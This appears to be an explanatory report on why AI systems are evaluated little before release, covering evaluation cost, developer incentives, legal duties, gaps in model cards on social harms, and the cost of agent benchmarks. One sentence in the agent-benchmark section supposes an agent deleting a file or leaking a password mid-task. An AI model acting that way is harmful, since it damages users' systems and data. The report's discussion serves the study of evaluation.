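# Barriers to Evaluating AI During Development: Effort, Cost, Incentives and Law

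## What it means to evaluate AI during development, and what gets in the way

AI evaluation is the systematic assessment of how an AI model or system behaves, through tests, expert probing or studies with people. A model is the trained component, such as a large language model. A system is the whole product, including the interface, the filters and the people who act on the output. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes how much the purposes vary: developers use some tests for "hill-climbing" (raising a score from one version to the next), buyers want to know whether a product suits their needs, and governance researchers look for misuse or loss of control.

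Pre-deployment evaluation takes place while a developer is building an AI system, or before anyone puts it to use. AI systems often reach the public with little evaluation of this kind, or with tests that reveal little about the harms people worry about. The usual explanations are that evaluation takes effort and money, that developers gain little from it, that the law seldom requires it, and that there is no agreement on what to measure. Evaluation can also become box-ticking, even where the law requires a test.

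### When evaluation happens

Evaluation can start before any code exists. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) puts a "value proposition" stage at the start of the lifecycle, when an organisation asks whether adding AI would improve on what it does now. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, notes that access to checkpoints lets evaluators track changes in a model's capabilities and behaviour. Testing of the near-finished product comes next. For health applications, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that clinicians and developers jointly set pass marks for each product stage based on clinical risk, rather than use universal cutoffs. After release, evaluation means monitoring and auditing the system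 in use.

Acting on an evaluation's findings takes much less work early in development than after a deployed product depends on the choices in question. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI projects in Africa and Asia Pacific, most of them at an early stage. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the advice was to rebalance the training data between men and women and to anonymise farmers' records before any public release. But evaluation still tends to come late. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) looked at an OECD catalogue of trust marks (labels for AI products or organisations that meet set criteria) and found that they mostly address validation and operation, and much less often design or data collection.

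Some evidence is also impossible to gather afterwards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that if nobody planned to record how often people used a system, under what conditions and with what failures, that information may be gone by the time a regulator asks for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-deployment results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Developers therefore need to test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, however good the earlier tests were.

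### The main forms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its main appeal is that it is easy to repeat. But it becomes less useful over time because, as Manheim points out, newer models' training data often includes the questions and sometimes the answers.

Expert probing, usually called red-teaming, is more flexible. Human testers or automated agents try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden output, and adapt as they go. A successful attempt shows that a failure is possible, but not how much it matters, because red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises this omission. A test that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds that current benchmarks are adequate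 for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For example, a system that fails once in 100,000 conversations would pass a test of 1,000 independent conversations about 99% of the time.

Studies with people let evaluators measure effects on human behaviour that they would have to guess using other methods. In a randomised trial, researchers assign some participants to work with the AI and others to work without it, then compare the outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) stresses that neither benchmarks nor red-teaming can support causal claims about human behaviour, because neither assigns people to groups at random. Trials need participants and time, though, and models may change while a trial runs.

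Evaluators can combine methods, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did in a pilot programme with three levels of testing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines these as model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people use it normally. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations took part and submitted seven AI applications.

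An impact assessment is a structured account, written before deployment, of whom a system may affect and how. Other fields used impact assessments before they were applied to AI. For example, under the Equator Principles of 2003, banks require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of their projects. The quality of an assessment depends on the evidence in it, since an author can complete one without running any tests.

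An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and the auditor is usually independent of the developer. An audit can use any of the methods above, but it differs from them in that the criteria are set in advance and someone is supposed to be accountable for the result.

Who evaluates a model matters as much as the method. In first-party evaluation, the developer evaluates its own model, with full access to it and a commercial interest in a good result. Third-party evaluation, by people outside the developer, is more credible but usually less well informed. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the most capable models had only the access that ordinary users have. Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for that access, and sometimes for money, so they are not always independent.

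### What gets in the way

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, divide the burden of an evaluation into the resources needed to develop it, those needed to run it (computing power, time, staff) and its intrusiveness, such as whether it requires access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupts a service. They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval takes the fewest resources and points the model to the relevant code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a pass is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to take the most resources. They suggest starting with HonestCyberEval and using the other two only if its result is worrying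 or unclear.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think cost explains very little of why developers don't evaluate AI during development. Their own audits used small teams and modest budgets and found material problems every time, which is decent evidence that useful evaluation can be affordable. But they also say that several hundred earlier audits and assessments made the work cheap for them, and the thirteen early-stage assessments were deliberately light. A developer doing this for the first time would probably pay more. The auditor's bill also leaves out the cost of delay, which can be larger for a company racing its competitors.

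Developers have weak incentives to evaluate their systems, because they pay for the tests while much of the benefit goes to other people. In the projects that Galdon Clavell and Magaard assessed, a team that followed every recommendation earned no certificate, no advantage in procurement and no better funding. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports similar problems in interviews with practitioners who measure harms such as stereotyping by language models. Some had too little time even to look for existing tests, and some faced disincentives to using them. Competition weakens the incentives further if customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, because careless developers can then make the same safety claims while spending less.

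According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, risk management for general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) is still largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. Elsewhere, evaluation depends on somebody choosing to pay for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The count excludes unpublished work, such as at least two audits that the same team finished, one of them of a system that scores 3.9 million children for risk.

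**Undefined concepts.** Nobody defined precisely what that same child-welfare system should measure. Officials described its output as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted entry into a programme that separates children from their families. Its developers had picked this target because it was the easiest of five candidates to predict. The model scored 0.94 on a measure of ranking, meaning that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, it would rank the separated child higher about 94% of the time. At the threshold that triggered alerts, it identified only 73% of the children who were separated. Both numbers are correct, but they measure how well the model predicted separation, not rights violations. This is a failure of validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

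**Box-ticking** is evaluation done to satisfy a requirement, in a way that could not change any decision about the system. Manheim observes that information that changes nobody's behaviour formally has no value. A test can be cheap without being box-ticking. HonestCyberEval is cheap, for example, but its result could decide whether a regulator asks for more.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example, a study of ASB 018, the US standard for validating software that interprets complex DNA samples in criminal cases. A forensic laboratory must test such software before using it in casework. The researchers examined five public validation reports and judged that all five could count as compliant. One of the standard's goals is to set limits on use wherever the software has failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures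 and set no such limits. The standard's vague verbs made this possible, because a laboratory can "address" or "consider" a factor with little or no testing. The sample is small, and what the laboratories reported may differ from what they did. Even so, at least one federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's output as evidence.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

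These barriers interact, and a small model helps to show how. It is this reference's own illustration, and all its figures are invented.

A test costs C and delays release at a further cost D. With probability p it finds a serious flaw, which saves the developer a loss L. If the law requires the test, a developer that skips it pays a fine F with probability q. A developer that cares only about money runs the test when

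pL + qF > C + D

Suppose a test costs $50,000 to run (C), delays release at a cost of $200,000 (D), and has a 2% chance (p) of preventing a $5 million loss to the developer (L). The test costs $250,000 in total and saves the developer an expected $100,000, so without a legal duty the developer skips it. If the flaw would do $50 million of harm in total, including the developer's loss, the expected saving to society is $1 million, four times the cost, and the test is well worth running. The developer still skips it, because most of the harm falls on others. Making the test free would not change this, since the delay alone costs more than the developer expects to save.

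A $1 million fine makes testing cheaper than skipping it if the chance of enforcement, q, is above 15%. At q = 20%, the expected fine is $200,000, and testing saves the developer $50,000 on average. At q = 5%, the expected fine is $50,000, and skipping the tests costs less on average.

The developer could also run a narrow test that costs $10,000, causes no delay, finds nothing and satisfies the rule. The table shows the developer's expected gain from each test, compared with skipping both.

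| | No duty | Fine of $1 million, q = 5% | Fine of $1 million, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test | −$150,000 | −$100,000 | +$50,000 |
| Narrow test | −$10,000 | +$40,000 | +$190,000 |

At q = 20%, the narrow test leaves the developer $190,000 better off, so the developer prefers it. The real test would save an expected $100,000 more than the narrow test but cost $240,000 more. A bigger fine would not change that comparison, because both tests avoid the fine. It can only move developers from no test to the narrow one. To get the real test, a regulator would have to reject the narrow one, cut the cost of delay, or make the developer bear more of the harm (above $12 million here).

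Real values for these quantities are hard to obtain. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a formal model of when to release an AI system, tries a range of delay costs because they differ between companies and releases and outsiders cannot observe them directly. L may be far smaller than $5 million for a company that sells its model to other businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the model's provider bears no liability for accidents and no direct loss of reputation, so its only reason to invest in safety is the effect on what its customers will pay.

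The model leaves out much that affects the decision to test. Reputation can favour testing, because a public failure is expensive, or discourage it, because publishing a bad result is embarrassing. Some staff want to test because they think it is right, and will argue for it even when it loses money. Knowing about a flaw can create legal risk, which gives a cautious legal department a reason not to look for one. The model also treats p, the probability of a flaw, as known, though estimating it may be the main reason to test.

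Seven cases illustrate these barriers, one or two at a time. Developers' published reports on social harms show weak incentives, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows cost, which rises when a model works through long tasks with tools. Responsible AI frameworks show the problem of undefined concepts. New York City's law on hiring software may show both box-ticking and the legal risk of learning about a problem. Medical devices in the United States show that a legal duty to evaluate can leave out the outcome patients care about. The European Union's rules for the most capable models are a test of a broader duty, and voluntary testing in the United States shows how much evaluation happens without a legal duty.

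## What developers publish about social harms, and why they leave gaps

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, a document that describes the model and gives results from some of the company's own tests. Many buyers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents instead of running tests themselves. The documents commonly include results on general capabilities but cover social harms less consistently. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) was the first large count of what developers report and leave out.

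### How the study worked

The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published alongside new models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, and 248 sources published after release. Of the later sources, 211 came from third parties, 17 from developers that tested only their own models, and 20 from developers that also tested competitors' models. All the models were foundation models, meaning general-purpose generative models not yet adapted to a particular use.

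Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A report got 0 for leaving a topic out, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for a problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for an evaluation with enough detail for a reader to understand it. The standard was lower for environmental impact and financial cost. A report could get 1 just for naming the type of chip or the training time, because a reader could use these to estimate the impact or cost.

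The scores only measure detail. A developer could get a 3 for a badly designed test, or for a good test that its model failed. The scoring looks fairly reliable, since two people who independently scored the same 390 items gave the same score 85% of the time.

The table shows how many of the 186 release-time reports left out each topic and how many scores the dataset contains for third-party evaluations. One third-party source can produce many scores because it may test several models.

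| Kind of impact | Example | Developer reports that leave it out | Third-party scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with a social group | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, culturally offensive images | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse results in some languages or accents | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Energy use, carbon emissions | 59% | 154 |
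| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from the training set | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | Cost of training and running the model | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data | 92% | 0 |

### How large the gap is

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64. Academic developers had the highest average of any sector, also 0.77, while industry and non-profits each averaged 0.56 and government bodies 0.36, so the overall developer average should be lower than 0.77. It is probably higher because it includes material that developers published after release, which tends to be more detailed. The developers' data contains 1,302 scores from release-time reports (186 reports times seven topics) and 191 from later material. Weighting the sector averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 for release-time reports alone, which is a better estimate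 of what a buyer can read on the day a model comes out.

The gap between developers and third parties is also smaller than it looks. A developer that publishes nothing about privacy gets a 0 for it, while an academic who publishes nothing about privacy isn't scored on it at all. The third-party sources were leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers, and the purpose of such papers is to describe an evaluation in detail. The developers' release-time average rises to about 1.7 if we count only the topics they mentioned. Developers do give less detail than third parties, but more than half of the gap comes from topics they leave out altogether.

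Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can send it thousands of questions and count the stereotypes in its answers, but they can't find out how many people labelled its training data, or what those people earned, unless the developer tells them. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports (8.06%) covered labour at all, and the researchers found no third-party evaluation of it. Outsiders also focus on popular models, so models from the United States and China get most of their attention.

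Reporting on environmental cost has declined the most clearly, with the average score falling from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. These averages vary widely because the samples are small (four models in the 2022 quarter and 11 in the last one). They also depend on which developers released models in each quarter. Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental cost across its eight releases, while Anthropic scored 0 on all nine of its releases.

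Comparisons within a single company are better evidence of a decline in reporting. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its newest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Their data end before any of today's leading models came out.

### What the interviewees said

The researchers also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Only five worked at for-profit companies, while two worked at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own professional contacts. The interview guide called for showing people charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation, which may have encouraged some to explain trends they had not noticed themselves. The interviews are decent evidence that certain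 motives exist in some companies, but they can't show how common those motives are.

One interviewee, who works on model design at a US company, said evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by law. The same person said bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate it is "something we downplay". An interviewee at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

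Reputation can also push developers to report more. Sensitive content is the topic they cover most often, and one interviewee said that it gets very intensive evaluation, especially at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses both its developer and the business that put it on a website. A university researcher said that companies already treat toxic output as a corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation.

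An evaluator at another US company said that firms run evaluations to comply with rules and to decide how much risk they will tolerate. A company can do both without publishing anything. Publishing risks embarrassment, and it benefits the company only if somebody outside rewards it.

Other interviewees cited a lack of resources. One at a non-profit said there were too few research staff to run social impact evaluations. An evaluator at a French company said that most categories have no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones takes a lot of time.

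### Difficulty or choice

The remedy for a reporting gap depends on whether it comes from difficulty or choice. Better tools and standard templates, which several interviewees asked for, would help developers that want to report and don't know how, but would do little about those that prefer not to. For those developers, Reuel and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure, along with "safe harbours" that would protect developers from legal penalties when they report problems in good faith.

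Environmental impact is the best test of why developers leave gaps, since they used to report it. Reporting may have become harder. One interviewee pointed out that emissions depend on a data centre's location, which some computing providers won't reveal. This could explain why a developer scores a 1 or a 2 instead of a 3, but it can't really explain a 0. Naming the chips or the training time is enough for a 1, and a developer almost certainly knows both, so most of the zeros look like a choice not to report.

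Developers may withhold chip types and training times mainly because these details also help competitors work out how much computing power a model took, rather than to avoid looking bad on climate. Developers that let anyone download their models tend to report more on both environmental impact and financial costs than those that keep their models closed. That pattern fits this explanation, but open developers may simply have stronger habits of transparency.

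Some figures come out well after a model's release. Environmental data for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large appeared roughly six to eighteen months later, and OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 after a year and a half. These companies could evidently produce the numbers, though perhaps not by launch day. By the time such figures appear, many customers have already chosen a model and built products on it.

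Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on labour and privacy to a lack of reliable methods. For labour, this explanation seems too generous to developers. A developer doesn't need a benchmark to state how many people it hired to label data, in which countries and at what pay, and published standards for fair conditions in this work already exist. Developers often hire labellers through outside companies, which makes these figures harder to collect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that these arrangements limit contact between labellers and the teams that use their work. But a developer could ask its suppliers for the figures or require them in the contract.

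Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the gaps in privacy reporting. Standard ways of protecting personal data are hard to apply to generative models, and testing for leaks takes specialist skill. Still, outside researchers produced 162 privacy scores with less access than the developers have. Developers may have other reasons to avoid the subject, including the legal risk of finding a leak.

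Gaps in reporting on bias have both methodological and political causes. People disagree about which harms count as bias. The 465 third-party scores show that bias evaluations exist, whatever their quality, although one interviewee said there were none. But when someone inside a company says it downplays bias for political reasons, better methods alone are unlikely to close the gaps.

### What companies test in private

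Published reports don't show which tests a developer ran but kept private. None of the reports in the study stated that the developer had skipped an evaluation, so when a report doesn't mention privacy, a reader can't tell whether the developer didn't test for it or didn't publish the results.

Some evidence suggests that private testing has grown. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested an AI system for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated testing pipelines, and in one, some developers had come to test for fairness out of habit. Companies may therefore have tested more in the same years that they published less. This is uncertain because the review covers all kinds of companies that build or use AI, few of which train foundation models.

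Even where companies test more than they publish, the testing may be poor. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, practitioners said that their companies gave responsible AI work (efforts to make AI fair, safe and transparent) lower priority than other development. They described deadlines that left time only for surface-level checks, and managers who resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worse at start-ups than at large companies. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. These are mostly self-reports from people who agreed to talk to researchers about responsible AI, and their colleagues may well care less about it.

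Practitioners told researchers that the threat of regulation helps them get money and staff for this work, much as the US interviewee suggested. But the review also covers organisations in regulated fields, such as finance and hiring, that made fairness testing a formal requirement and then rarely provided people with the skills to do it.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, give a closer view of what happens to test results. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models that other companies supply. One participant, who works on AI governance for a company that makes case management software, said that some teams launch without evaluating at all. This person had asked colleagues what they would do if a product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers are supported by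 the documents it draws on. The best answer was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

That is close to box-ticking. Another participant said that when a problem turns up late in development, the team launches anyway and promises to deal with it later, but then nobody pays for the fix.

Teams also struggle to act on results even when they want to, a problem that affected 17 of the 19 participants. One team asked a range of people to try its training chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. But the team couldn't tell from the test whether to rewrite the instructions to the model, change the chatbot's persona or shorten its replies. A low numerical score can be just as unhelpful, because the fault might lie in the model, the instructions or the search system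 that finds documents for it. Finding a flaw saves a developer money only if the developer can fix it or is willing to hold the product back, so this problem weakens the incentive to test.

### Will buyers demand evaluation?

If customers want evidence about social harms, developers have a commercial reason to publish it, perhaps without a law requiring them to. Customers could also treat silence as a bad sign. Developers with good results would then publish them to stand out, those with average results would have to follow, and only those with the worst results would stay silent.

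In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) point out that large technology companies rarely change even the colour of a button without running an experiment, and argue that AI vendors could win customers by publishing credible evidence. There are already some signs of this. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining how a model reaches its outputs gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it.

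However, buyers often don't ask. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly bought a licence for a generative AI platform under terms that banned any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, so it was better placed than most buyers to notice the clause. The vendor agreed to remove it when the school objected, but only in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been part of a standard contract, in which case less careful customers have probably signed it.

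Their second example is a leading US law firm that spent more than a year trying out a generative AI legal assistant. According to press coverage from 2024, the firm had no rigorous measure of whether the tool improved productivity, though it may have started measuring since then. Clients have been pressing law firms to use AI to cut costs, and firms can adopt it without evaluating it.

Most of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed pay for access to someone else's model, which makes them customers of model developers. Several used public benchmarks and leaderboards to shortlist models. None ran the large standard benchmark suites on their own products, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. If customers don't trust general scores to predict how a model will behave in their product, a developer gains few sales by publishing another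 score. Customers might give more weight to tests that resemble their own use, but a developer with thousands of different customers can't run a separate test for each.

Buyers can run these tests themselves, and sometimes learn things they would otherwise miss. Two researchers who contributed to *The Law of Evaluation* also worked with Colorado's labour department on a randomised trial of an AI tool that helps staff gather facts for benefit claims. The staff liked the tool, and the results were better than the department's historical figures, but staff who used it were no faster than the control group. A department that relied on user satisfaction, as many buyers do, would have wrongly concluded that the tool saved time.

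A bigger problem with relying on buyers is that many of the people who bear social harms aren't customers. A bank choosing a chatbot has good reason to ask whether it will insult account holders, but much less reason to ask what the data labellers earned or how much electricity the training used. Half of developers' reports cover sensitive content and fewer than one in ten cover labour, which is roughly what one would expect if developers were responding to customers. Stronger demand from buyers might improve reporting on toxicity and accuracy without improving it in the categories that developers report on least.

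Public bodies could ask these questions on other people's behalf. US federal agencies buy a lot of AI, and in 2025 guidance the White House told them to test high-impact systems before use and to keep the right to test in their contracts. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses in 2024 that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and traveller screening, yet its evaluation plan for 2025 didn't mention AI. Ho and colleagues found the same omission at several other agencies, though agencies may test AI outside these plans.

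Even when an agency publishes measurements, they can leave out harms. In an older budget document, the Department of Homeland Security reported beating every target for a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. The measures included how often the system was running and the value of the drugs it helped to seize, but not how often it flagged the wrong person.

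## The cost of testing AI agents: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Weak incentives explain much of what developers leave out of their reports on social harms. Many tests for these harms are fairly cheap, because a tester only has to send a model some questions and score the answers. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor, and a single test of one can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. If cost determines what developers test, the effect should show up in agent testing.

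The most detailed public accounts of what it costs to test AI agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton University. HAL runs many agents through the same benchmarks and records the cost of each run.

### How a run works

Each task in an agent benchmark comes with a starting environment and a way to check the result. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent gets a real software project with a reported bug and has to change the code to fix it. The model can't open files or run commands by itself, so a layer of software called the scaffold gives it instructions, passes its commands to the tools and sends back the results. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop continues until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit. One attempt at one task is called a rollout.

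Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually shorter than a word. A scaffold typically sends the model the whole history again at every step, so costs rise faster than the number of steps. If the opening instructions take s tokens and each step adds g more, a run of T steps makes the model read

Ts + gT(T − 1)/2 tokens

With invented values of 5,000 for s and 2,000 for g, the model reads 140,000 tokens in a 10-step run and 1.76 million in a 40-step run, over twelve times as many. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, so the input for these runs would cost $1.40 and $17.60. OpenAI takes 90% off for text it has stored from earlier steps and charges 25% extra to store new text. On those terms the input costs about $0.40 and $2.70, which still makes the longer run nearly seven times as expensive before adding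 the cost of what the model writes.

The choice of model affects the cost even more. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) was published, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The scaffold also affects the cost, because it determines how much text the model reads and how often it retries. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577. Both the model and the scaffold differ between these runs, so we can't tell how much of the ninefold difference in cost comes from each. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or made it worse.

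### The leaderboard's bill

Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages about $1.84 per rollout, $494 per model-benchmark pair, and $4,400 per model.

These averages are rough. Some models ran at two reasoning settings and some benchmarks used two scaffolds, so many pairings include several runs. The team also left out one pairing, Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else put together.

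Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, added up the costs in a later version of HAL's records and got about $46,000 for 242 passes, or $190 each, where a pass is one agent attempting every task in one benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes this figure as an independent reproduction, but Ndzomga is one of HAL's authors and used HAL's own data, so the figure confirms HAL's arithmetic but not the underlying prices.

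Typical passes cost much less than the headline figures. Ndzomga lists costs for seven of the benchmarks. The median costs total about $800, and the costs of the most expensive pass on each benchmark total about $7,600.

The $40,000 mostly paid for a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence because agents are inconsistent. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which success can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the eight-attempt success rate would be under 2%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, and a single attempt can't show which are which. Eight attempts at each task would raise HAL's bill to about $320,000. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability,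 so the leaderboard doesn't cover today's best agents.

### What other tests cost

The table compares the cost of one pass through several agent benchmarks. The HAL figures come from Ndzomga. The June 2026 prices come from a public leaderboard that *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used to compare three recent models. The last two rows are Hugging Face's estimates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one pass |
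|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (HAL) | 50 customer service requests | Median $22, highest $180 |
| GAIA (HAL) | 165 research questions | Median $140, highest $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (HAL) | 50 software faults | Median $163, highest $1,600 |
| SWE-bench Verified (June 2026) | 500 software faults | $715 to $935 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (June 2026) | 517 software faults | $641 to $2,270 |
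| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

The $2,829 run of GAIA cost about twenty times the median and scored only 28.5%. The best GAIA score on the project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, is 74.5%, from an agent that cost $178 to run. A test that isn't thorough can still be expensive if the agent keeps repeating steps without making progress.

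*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is expensive because it requires an agent to replicate machine learning papers from scratch, including the experiments. Hugging Face puts the fees for the tested model at about $8,000 and grading by another AI model at $1,320. Most of the remaining cost is computing hardware. Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, but one model's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute.

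Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A tester who always wants results for the newest model therefore gets little benefit from falling prices. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as its predecessor's. Astra costs an average of $3.26 per task on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and Claude Fable 5.1, which gets the same overall score, costs $7.63. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.18 but scores lower.

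### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shrink

A static benchmark consists of questions that a model answers in one go, without tools. Testers have found ways to make these benchmarks much shorter. According to Hugging Face, one team got nearly the same ranking of models from HELM, a large suite of static tests, with 100 to 200 times less computation. Another team used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000, to estimate models' scores on it with an error of about 2%. This works because most of the questions are redundant, and the differences between models tend to show up on a small share of them.

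Agent benchmarks are already short. The eight that Ndzomga studied have 45 to 307 tasks, about the size of the shortened MMLU. Keeping a tenth of a 50-task benchmark would leave five tasks, so an agent could only score in multiples of 20%. The tasks also have less in common than exam questions do. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks is 0.03, so success on one barely predicts success on another. The correlation is low partly because each task was run only once, which makes the results noisy. Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks are hard, so a subset chosen with one scaffold is less reliable for another.

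Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the information the task provides about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30%, and only 0.05 when p is 95%. Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks therefore loses little information about which agent is better, and it removes 44–70% of the benchmark, making it about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face reports the reduction as 2 to 3.5 times.

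The shorter tests preserve rankings much better than scores. Even in Ndzomga's hardest setting, where the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but predictions of their scores got much worse. A ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but a developer deciding whether an agent is safe enough to release needs to know how often it fails, and rare failures take more tests to find.

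### Newer ways to save

Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of each task instead of the number of tasks. They trained two small predictors on records of earlier agents, one to recognise runs that will succeed and one to recognise runs that will fail. When either predictor's confidence is high enough, the software stops the run and records the predicted result. In one example, an agent fixed a fault at step 23 and then took another 22 steps to test the fix. Across three benchmarks, stopping early saved 13–26% of steps and shifted agents' scores by one or two percentage points on average.

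This saving multiplies with the saving from using fewer tasks, but stopping a run early means safety tests can miss harmful behaviour. An agent that has already fixed the fault could still delete a file or leak a password before finishing, and a tester who stops the run won't see it.

Several other methods have appeared since July 2026:

- Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, choose tasks by their descriptions alone, spreading the sample across categories and lengths. For one agent, 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a score within 0.8 percentage points of the full result.
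- She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used 574 past test runs of a data analysis agent at Meta. With 200 of 519 questions, their best method was off by about one percentage point on average.
- Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, don't run the agent at all. They predict a model's score on agent benchmarks from its answers to a small set of cheap static questions, with an average error under 4% and at less than 1% of the cost.

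Asgari and colleagues' example is probably better than the typical result. When She and Lin used a similar share of their benchmark, the average error was between 2 and 3 points, depending on the method. Their results also suggest that careful selection helps less than one might expect, since 200 questions chosen at random gave an average error of only 1.8 points.

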